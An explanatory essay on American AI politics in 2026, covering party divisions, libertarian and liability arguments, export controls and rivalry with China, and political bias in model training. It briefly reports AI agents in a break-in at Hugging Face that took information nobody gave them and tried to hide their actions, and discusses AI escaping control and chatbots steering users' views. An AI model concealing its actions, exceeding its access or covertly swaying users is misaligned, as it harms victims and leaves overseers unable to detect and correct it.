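Some Democrats want investment in data centers. In 2025, Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, welcomed Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on them in his state. These Democrats fear that a halt to construction would reduce jobs and tax revenue and send the industry elsewhere.

Others distrust the warnings because of where they come from. An executive who says his product could end the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that talk of all-powerful machines adds to the hype and draws attention away from companies that exploit workers and take other people's data.

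Sanders distrusts the executives too, but he treats their warnings as an admission. He argues that if they acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them continue. The Hugging Face break-in strengthens his case because the victim was outside the company that built the agents. A sceptic could accept that and still say the break-in shows the need for ordinary liability law, since it was far less serious than extinction.

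For a third group, extinction is the main issue. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the Sanders bill and spoke only for himself, told Cappelletti that the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". This concern divided Democrats before Sanders took it up. In 2024, the Democratic-controlled California legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's bill on catastrophic AI harms. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

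Not everyone who shares the fear wants a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". Left-wing parties abroad are also divided over AI at work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) found that social democrats are more willing to adopt it than the radical left.

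Casar has tried to unite Democrats by blaming the same companies for AI's effects on jobs, safety and surveillance. He told Politico that the party was "in the wilderness" on AI and that Democrats should become "AI populists" (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). By this he meant standing with people who expect AI to enrich a few billionaires while making everyone else "poorer, less safe and less free". This message offers little to a Democratic governor who wants money from Amazon.

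### Obama's advice and the new majority

In September 2026, Barack Obama was privately urging Democrats to make AI a top priority, Basu reported, citing The New York Times. Party leaders agreed more readily that the issue was urgent than on what policy to adopt. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called his members to a meeting on September 15 to discuss what to do. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan committee that could demand documents and testimony. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews. Possible presidential candidates were also taking positions. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, published a plan to regulate AI, and Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies.

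Democratic leaders do not appear to have published a joint plan on AI since they won both chambers of Congress in November, but some activists have already made proposals. In *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published by In These Times, Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro of the campaign group Make the Road Action call for public oversight of AI, a tax on AI companies and a guaranteed job for workers who fear being left behind.

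An activist group's canvassers say voters of both parties raised electricity bills, job losses and the use of surveillance companies in immigration enforcement. More than 77% of the voters they surveyed in northeastern Pennsylvania were worried about the growth of data centers. Canvassers don't reach a random sample, and the group had campaigned against politicians who took the industry's money, so this is weak evidence about the whole electorate. But it suggests that the activists pressing Democrats hardest on AI care more about bills and jobs than about extinction.

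The activists also demand that Democrats call the heads of AI companies before Congress to answer questions about safety failures, surveillance and lost jobs. Trump could veto a tax or a jobs guarantee, but he can't veto hearings, and from January Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue the subpoenas themselves.

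## Can a free-market view accept rules against catastrophe?

Many progressives want federal officials to approve advanced AI before companies release it. Libertarians start from the opposite default, which Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls permissionless innovation. People may build and sell new technology without asking first, and the government mostly enforces existing laws. Under the alternative, the precautionary principle, developers must show that a product is safe before they sell it. Thierer calls this the "mother, may I" approach in R Street's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*. The tech right makes many of the same arguments, but libertarians also use them against Trump.

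### Ignorance and capture

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Libertarians apply this argument to forecasts about technology. The economist John Cochrane argues that regulators have failed to foresee the effects of major inventions from the printing press to the internet (summarised in *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*). More recently, the European Commission's 2021 draft AI law had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT came out.

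But the companies can't foresee the effects either, and officials can require testing without predicting the results. Forecasters also err by expecting too little. Winter and Bullock recall in *Radical Optionality* that official forecasts underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade. Ignorance is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but also a reason to collect information. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute accepts part of this. After Anthropic announced Mythos, he argued for disclosure instead of approval in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026).

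Like the tech right, libertarians expect early rules to protect established companies, since a start-up can't afford an approval process that Google could easily afford. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a partial remedy in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). They would regulate large developers rather than particular models or uses, so small firms would be exempt. The large firms could still shape the rules, and Ball now works for one of them, OpenAI. He announced in *That Untravell'd World* (Ball, 2026) that he would join in July to lead a policy team.

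### The cost of delay

Patients who die because a drug arrived a year late rarely know that it would have saved them. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, counts such deaths among the hidden harms of "saying no". He adds that companies learn by building, and that regulation stopped this learning in nuclear power. *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), a statement from the technology think tank ITIF, similarly argues that a ban on superintelligence would prevent medical breakthroughs.

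These losses have to be weighed against the risk. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, so that a year's delay would mean a million more deaths. If the delay also cut the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about 8 million of the world's 8 billion people on average. A cut of about 0.0125 points would be enough to offset the deaths. These figures are only illustrative, and if nobody used the delay to make AI safer, the million people would die with no reduction in risk. The losses from delay are a strong argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against a month-long test.

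### When there is no second trial

Trial and error works when people survive the error, notice it and can correct it. After an air crash, for example, investigators study what went wrong and engineers make the next aircraft safer. Nobody could learn from an error that caused extinction, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Thierer quotes, wrote that our approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error".

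Suppose each new generation of frontier models carries a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe. Over fifty generations, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. But if developers learn enough from smaller accidents to halve the risk with each generation, the total stays below 2% however many generations follow. The total risk therefore depends heavily on whether small accidents teach developers how to prevent large ones.

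The events of 2026 partly support the libertarian view. Anthropic discovered Mythos's hacking ability before giving the public access, and developers learned from the break-in at Hugging Face that their test environments were too weak. But the agents in that break-in tried to hide their actions. If a more capable system succeeded in hiding its behaviour, its developers might not get a small accident to learn from.

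Thierer doesn't rule out precaution. He wrote in 2023 that some precautionary regulation may be necessary against risks that are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic", and gave autonomous weapons as his example. He regarded superintelligence as a more open-ended problem. He also warned that people who call every new technology an existential threat will make the public stop listening. By his test, the case for rules gets stronger as the danger becomes easier to observe. Mythos made the danger from hacking much more tangible, but the evidence that AI could permanently escape human control is still indirect.

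The economist Tyler Cowen argued in a 2023 essay that nobody can predict the course of a change as large as AI, so people should give little weight to any particular story of doom. Critics called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", because not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect safety. One participant in the discussion of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* argued that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic as well as pessimists more optimistic.

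In a reply to a congressman in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball gave more specific reasons for doubting that AI will kill everyone. He thinks researchers have made reassuring progress on alignment, and that even extreme intelligence has limits in solving practical problems. He also expects companies to restrict what AI agents know, since a chipmaker won't want an agent to pass its secrets to a rival. The Hugging Face break-in weakens that last argument, because the agents took information that nobody had given them. Ball makes an exception for biology, where he finds it plausible that an AI could design a weapon capable of wiping out humanity.

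Regulation can be hard to reverse too. Ball told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that his big concern was locking society into "some suboptimal dynamic". But governments can repeal most rules, and Trump repealed some on his first day back in office. A worldwide surveillance state might be as permanent as the disaster it was meant to prevent. Lock-in is therefore a strong objection to global control of computing but a weak one to a duty to test models.

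### The power to police computing

Thierer doubts that anyone could enforce a global limit on AI without watching scientists and ordinary computer users, because chips and data, unlike the uranium that inspectors track, are common and have many lawful uses. Even that surveillance might fail. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built them on a huge scale. In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman apply the argument to Bernie Sanders's bill, objecting to its prison terms and to a new department with power over computation.

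Training a frontier model currently takes a huge data center, which is far easier to find than a laptop. A government could inspect a few dozen of these sites without monitoring the public. But as methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing, so officials would have to lower the computing threshold for inspection or leave some dangerous models uninspected. Inspection might stay narrow for some years, though perhaps not permanently.

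Libertarians can also point to a real case of abuse. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, use its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't separate them from its other users, so it shut the models down. Londoño (2026) writes in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the company got the controls lifted weeks later through private talks, and that officials never published a standard for what counts as safe. He considers this worse than formal licensing, which at least comes with published reasons and a right of appeal. Cowen wrote in *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that such a move could cripple AI progress, and disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board.

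The episode can also support the case for legislation. When the White House restricted Mythos earlier in the year, Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* replied that this happens when there is no actual regulation. Governments won't ignore a model that can break into banks, so refusing to pass a law leaves officials to improvise.

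### What a bankrupt firm can't pay

Libertarians say that existing law covers real harms. Fraud is illegal with or without AI, and tort law lets victims of careless companies sue for compensation. These laws penalize harm after it happens, so officials don't have to predict it.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, object that the summer's cyberattacks happened while companies were still testing their models. They cite a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of failed experiments. Hacking is already a crime, but Hugging Face can sue only after the damage is done. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the testing.

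Liability also fails when the damage is greater than the company's wealth. Take a firm worth $100 billion that runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage:

- The expected harm is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion.
- The firm can't pay more than the $100 billion it has, so its expected payment is at most 1% of that, or $1 billion.

The firm therefore bears a hundredth of the risk it creates. Suppose it could halve the risk by spending $5 billion on safety. This would spare everyone else about $50 billion in expected harm but save the firm only $500 million, so a firm that cared only about profit wouldn't spend the money. Ball makes the same point in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, using an example in which Anthropic is worth $800 billion and a cyberattack does $5 trillion in damage.

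### Punitive damages and insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, wants to strengthen liability. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that current law is weak because victims generally have to prove negligence and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. Weil would introduce strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite.

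Strict liability alone can't make a bankrupt firm pay $10 trillion, so Weil would have courts charge for that risk earlier, through punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose the firm is worth $100 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm's expected payment is only $10 million. If the same carelessness has a 10% chance of causing a small accident first, courts could make up the missing $990 million by awarding $9.9 billion in punitive damages for that accident, which the firm could afford. With the original 1% risk, however, the award would have to be $990 billion, almost ten times what the firm is worth.

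Weil would allow these damages only to the extent that the best ways to prevent the small accident would also reduce the large risk. Otherwise, he admits, companies might prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings but do little to prevent the catastrophe.

Insurance would make companies pay before anything goes wrong. If the firm with a 1% risk had to buy $500 billion of cover, an insurer would charge at least $5 billion, and less if the firm reduced the risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) suggests requiring cover for training as well as deployment. By February 2026 he wanted the required amount to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). But insurers could not cover $10 trillion, and no court could award damages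 after extinction. Weil accepts that liability has limits and that other policies may also be needed.

Free-market critics have several replies. Ball despises the idea of judges and juries second-guessing how companies design their software. Weil's plan would also make a court estimate the chance of an event that never happened. If the court put the risk in the example at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award would rise to $99 billion and take almost everything the firm has. Compulsory insurance could work as a licence, because a company that no insurer would cover couldn't train a model.

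A reader of Ball's newsletter suggested that markets already reward safe labs with cheaper capital and insurance. That helps with ordinary accidents, but investors can't lose more than they put in, so they too ignore most of a $10 trillion loss. Ball would let states authorise private bodies to set safety standards. According to YesPress, labs that complied would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This would give labs a reason to join, but bodies competing for their business may be tempted to set easy standards. OpenAI, Ball's employer, could benefit from the protection.

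### Where libertarians divide

Thierer wants Congress to override state AI laws. In April 2025 he urged a House committee to adopt a "learning period" moratorium, a month before the committee proposed one. Ball also proposed pre-emption in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. Other libertarians distrust a single national rule because people can leave a badly governed state more easily than they can leave the country. Senator Rand Paul opposed the 2025 moratorium. Which side someone takes probably depends on whether they fear federal power more than California's regulators.

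Libertarians often defend open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, as a check on both the state and the largest labs. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) argues that fear of open models helps China gain ground. But a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it, and few insurers would cover a product that strangers can change. Accepting Weil's insurance requirement could therefore mean giving up open-weight releases of the most advanced models.

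Export controls also divide them. Andrew Langer, president of the free-market Institute for Liberty, wants "A light touch at home. A firm grip abroad." *Congress Missed Chance to Keep America Ahead in AI* (Langer, 2025) assumes that the government can keep the two separate. The Fable episode suggests that it can't, because a restriction on foreigners also took the model away from Americans.

Free-market thinkers disagree most about whether the risk of catastrophe justifies any state action. Ball opposes "literally almost all AI regulation" but supports rules against catastrophic misuse, partly because national defence is a basic reason to have a state. He also expects security officials to try to monopolise powerful AI, and thinks libertarians who deny the danger are giving up their chance to limit those officials. He quotes Cowen, who wants oversight that gives governments some control "but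 not too much control". Ball has lost allies among accelerationists because of his position, according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*.

Even Cato's Juan Londoño wants Congress to replace the White House's improvised vetting with a law limited to significant risks. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees a chance for this after the midterms, because new members want regulation and Trump can veto anything heavy-handed. If he is right, a narrow law against catastrophe is more likely than either the Sanders ban or no law at all.

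## Does rivalry with China favour speed or restraint?

While libertarians worry about what the American government might do with powerful AI, national-security hawks worry more about the Chinese government. Like Trump, who says that whoever wins AI wins, the hawks think the country leading in AI will have the strongest economy, the best weapons and the best spies.

Hawks draw different conclusions from this premise. Some want American companies to build faster. Others want to keep advanced chips from China, protect American labs from spies, test models for weapons risks or negotiate limits with Beijing. Many want several of these, and neither party has settled on one. Distrust of China is one of the few opinions that Republicans and Democrats in Congress still share, so hawks can usually find allies in the other party.

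### A Manhattan Project for AI

The best-known proposal for speed came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose members are appointed by the leaders of both parties in Congress. MeriTalk reported that the first of the commission's 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the defence-software company Palantir, argued that the first countries to exploit a new technology can change the global balance of power.

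The commission said the United States and China were "neck and neck" in emerging technologies in general, with the leader varying from one technology to another, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. That assessment didn't show that China had caught up in AI or had started a crash programme of its own. A public American project might persuade China to start one.

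A faster American lab also helps China if Chinese spies can copy its model's weights, so some hawks care more about security at the labs than about speed. Testing appeals to hawks too, because they can worry that a model might help someone make a virus without believing that AI will escape human control. In December 2024 the Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran joined two Democrats and an independent in proposing the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill to create a federal office that would review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks.

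### The June 2026 directive

Trump's June 2026 directive on AI in the military and intelligence agencies combines several of these aims. It is a presidential memorandum, so Congress did not vote on it. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, agencies must adopt the most advanced models quickly and buy them from several companies. The systems they use must be "robust, steerable, controllable". Companies can partner with the government to protect their models from foreign threats.

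The memorandum replaced one that Joe Biden had signed in October 2024. The fact sheet accuses Biden's version of imposing "ideological mandates" and leaving the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Both presidents wanted the military to use more AI, but Biden's memorandum also directed the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

Hawks have their own reasons to want progress on alignment, because commanders have little use for weapons that ignore orders. But another rule in the directive could make safety harder. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, Trump told agencies to make sure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or modify a system the armed forces depend on. As the fact sheet words it, this would apply even to a company that wanted to switch off a model because of a dangerous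 fault.

### Whether to sell Nvidia's chips to China

Hawks have disagreed with Trump most openly over chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and Biden's officials restricted those a year later.

Trump first tightened the rules, then loosened them. In April 2025 his administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had made to comply with Biden's limits, but reversed that decision in July. In December he said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if it paid the United States 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Commerce Department adopted case-by-case reviews the next month.

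David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban would give the market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. Hawks reply that Chinese labs lack computing power more than anything else, and that the Chinese military could also use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia says the Chinese military has not bought its chips.

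The sales so far give neither side much support. H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Such small sales can't have made China much stronger or more dependent on Nvidia. But Chinese companies still want the best American chips. Smugglers bring in restricted ones through other countries, and Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes Chinese AI companies trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing abroad.

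Congress had already tried to limit Trump's discretion. In October 2025 the Senate added a proposal by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren to its annual defence bill. The proposal would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and negotiators dropped it in December. Lawmakers tried again in 2026 with four bills.

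| Bill | What it would do | Sponsors and votes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more say over exports | Republicans Jim Banks and Brian Mast; a House committee approved Mast's version 42 to 2 |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track where advanced chips are and report diversions | Republican Tom Cotton in the Senate; a House committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 |
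| Match Act | Press allies to stop supplying China with chipmaking equipment | Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch, Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad | Republican Mike Lawler; the House passed it 369 to 22 |

The main opposition came from outside Congress. Sacks spoke out against the Overwatch bill while still at the White House. A trade association whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google asked congressional leaders in September to leave chip tracking out of the defence bill, because foreign buyers might stop trusting American products. Roll Call, citing Axios, notes that Anthropic did not join the lobbying. Anthropic may sincerely fear Chinese AI, but it would also gain from weaker Chinese competitors. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026)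 makes a conservative case against adding the chip limits, arguing that they would harm an American industry.

A scandal in November gave the hawks more support. Nvidia's Huang admitted to an affair, and press reports identified the woman as Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia. American officials suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Nvidia's Huang resigned on November 12, but the company reinstated him later that month. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that politicians from both parties demanded answers, including Republican Senate leader John Thune and Democratic leader Schumer. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters there was a "developing consensus" for limiting exports.

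Trump and Vance stood by Huang. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vance had offered to let Nvidia's board speak to administration officials. He said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had followed the law. Republican senators were as hostile as Democrats. Katie Britt of Alabama called his support for selling older chips "totally unacceptable", and Ricketts said he didn't believe a word Huang said (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

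Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, backed the chip bills for the first time that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to put three of them into the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so Trump could block the chip rules only by vetoing the whole bill. Banks was still urging the Senate to pass it a few days later.

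Trump has not opened Blackwell sales to China, and reviews of H200 sales would continue, so the ban would mainly stop him from offering Blackwell chips to Xi Jinping, China's leader, in a trade deal. Schumer accuses Trump of having already "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replies that Biden also let technology flow to China and that Trump's controls are stricter.

Voters seem to side with the hawks, though less uniformly than Congress. A survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute found that 57% favoured strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

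None of these bills would slow an American lab. They could give the United States more time before China catches up, but American companies could use that time either to work on safety or to extend their lead.

### A two-player example

A simple game shows why people who agree about the rivalry can disagree about speed. The United States and China each choose to race or to hold back. The numbers are invented for illustration, and higher numbers are better.

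| Choices | Results if racing carries no shared danger | Results with a shared danger of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 for the racer, −1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 0 each |

The first case has no shared danger. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

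An AI that escapes control or helps terrorists could harm both countries, whichever one built it. To represent this danger, we can subtract 2 from both countries' results whenever either one races. If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, with 3 instead of 2. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, with 0 instead of −1. Each country's best choice is to match the other, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

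Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. The United States can expect 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, by holding back and 2*p* by racing, so holding back is better if *p* is more than one half. If the shared danger is *d* instead of 2, holding back is better when *p* × *d* is greater than 1. With a danger of 4, holding back is better if *p* is more than one quarter. With a danger below 1, the United States should race even if China is certain to hold back.

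An accelerationist may think *d* is small, as Trump does when he calls the danger a hoax. A hawk may think *d* is large but *p* is close to zero, because China would cheat. They support the same policy, but different evidence would change their minds. A serious accident might persuade the accelerationist, while the hawk would want a way to check what Chinese labs are doing. Inspectors could look for large data centres, and the location tracking in Cotton's bill might one day help verify an agreement as well as catch smugglers.

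Chinese beliefs about AI risk matter as much as American ones. If China's leaders see no danger, they will race regardless of what the United States does, and the best American response is to race too, however much Americans fear the technology.

The game treats each country as one decision-maker, although several American companies are racing each other, and it assumes that the two countries start level. It also leaves out the option of forcing the other side to stop. A strategy paper from the think tank RAND includes that option among seven strategies that run from American dominance to a global moratorium. The paper treats how near the danger is and whether restraint is possible as open questions, and recommends that the government invest now in keeping its options open, partly by developing technology to verify agreements. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who summarises the paper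 in *Import AI 473*, thinks current American policy looks most like its acceleration strategy, which relies on markets to produce safety along the way.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The gap has sometimes been smaller. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, a similar model. These comparisons leave out any models that labs keep to themselves, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos.

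Some people in China's AI industry also say they are behind. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that worries American developers, and said Chinese companies may need to speed up to reach that level (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

A seven-month lead leaves room for some caution. If a safety review delayed every American release by 30 days, the lead would shrink by about a month in total, provided that the labs kept working on their next models during the review. A complete halt would shrink the lead by a month for every month it lasted, unless China stopped as well. The rivalry is therefore a much better argument against a long pause by the United States alone than against testing.

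Nobody knows whether such a lead decides national power. If Chinese companies can match each American model within months, the leader gains little lasting advantage, and how well armies and factories use AI may matter more. A small lead could become decisive if AI starts to improve itself quickly, because the leader would pull further ahead. But rapid self-improvement would also give people less time to notice and correct a system that pursued the wrong goals, so a hawk who uses it to argue for winning the race also has to accept a larger value for *d*.

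### What Chinese officials say about the danger

Americans who want to race often say that China will never slow down, while those who want talks quote Chinese warnings about AI. Both groups can find official statements to support their view.

Chinese officials have dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" and see calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, Thorbecke writes. In September 2026 Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart, according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). In July the government also denounced American chip limits as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). The same month, a People's Daily commentary by Huan Yu Ping (2026) urged countries to give up zero-sum thinking about AI, an appeal that serves China's interest in getting more American chips.

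But Chinese policymakers were discussing loss of control well before the American companies' warnings that September. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) traces the subject through official safety frameworks from 2024 and 2025, and notes that Xi has stressed keeping AI under human control. Thorbecke adds that a newer version of the framework warns AI may develop in a self-accelerating way.

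*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post (jacquesthibs, 2026), describes an essay published in mid-November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. The essay warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

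The essay makes it harder to argue that the Chinese leadership has never considered the danger, but it is weaker evidence that China would hold back. It doesn't call for a slowdown, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a sign that policy has changed. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In the game's terms, the essay suggests that some influential people in China think *d* is large, but it is little evidence about *p*.

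Each side could learn more about the other through talks. Henry Kissinger, who was not a dove, called for AI arms-control talks with China shortly before he died in 2023. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, according to CISS (2026), the Tsinghua centre that runs them. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

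Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short published record of the meeting adds little detail. Hawks who expect China to cheat will want to know how each side could check the other's compliance before they count this as restraint.

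## Is training a model to behave well a form of political censorship?

Keeping AI under human control doesn't settle which humans decide what it does. A chatbot's developer decides most of this by choosing what the model refuses and which answers are rewarded in training. These methods can stop a model from explaining how to make nerve gas. Many conservatives say companies have also used them to give models liberal opinions, and call the result "woke AI".

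### Where politics can get in

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train it to behave well, often by having people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the model until that program scores its answers highly. Some companies also write down principles. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and has trained models to criticise and revise their own answers using it. A developer can also put a standing instruction, called a system prompt, at the start of every conversation.

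Much of the training that teaches a model to behave well has nothing to do with politics, but some of it can affect political answers. When raters compare answers about whether the country should admit fewer immigrants, those who favour immigration may honestly find an answer that stresses its benefits more helpful, and the model will learn to stress them. A rule against hateful content also requires someone to decide which opinions are hateful. Skipping this training wouldn't guarantee a neutral model, because the text it first learned from may also lean one way.

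In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues measured how much raters' politics can affect a model's answers. They trained pairs of identical small models on simulated feedback based on real survey answers. The simulated raters were 90% Democrats for one copy and 90% Republicans for the other. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the copies chose different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the type of model. In every run, the copy with mostly Democratic raters gave more Democratic answers on average.

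Lighter training cut the disagreement to 3% or 4% in the two types of model tested. Mixing the two parties' feedback also nearly removed it. So lopsided feedback can tilt a model even if nobody intends it, though the experiment doesn't show that the big companies' feedback is lopsided.

### The Gemini pictures

The conservative charge gained much of its force in February 2024. Users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of the Founding Fathers, Vikings, popes and German soldiers from 1943, and got people of various races and both sexes. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google soon stopped it from drawing people. The company said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense.

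Google plainly didn't want images of Black Nazis, so this was partly a failure of alignment, the effort to make a system do what its developers intend. But the aim of the tuning reflected a choice about race that many conservatives reject, and Google made that choice without telling users. These conservatives had seen other examples, such as when ChatGPT wrote a poem admiring Joe Biden in early 2023 after declining to write one about Donald Trump.

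A slanted chatbot can influence people who don't share its politics. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans play a mayor dividing a city budget. Each participant got advice from a chatbot that the researchers had secretly told to be liberal, conservative or neutral. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot moved 5.7 points of the budget away from education, and Republicans who talked to the liberal one moved 6.6 points away from public safety. People who noticed the bias were still influenced by it. The researchers used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. They also measured opinions right after the conversation, so the effect may not last.

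### How far do models lean?

Models lean left in most measurements, but the size of the lean varies. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left, and both Democrats and Republicans saw the slant. Respondents saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models and the second strongest in models from Elon Musk's xAI, which he promotes as an alternative to woke AI.

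The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) describes a Washington Post analysis of newer models on about 29 sensitive topics. In that analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all the topics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and it never gave a right-leaning view alone.

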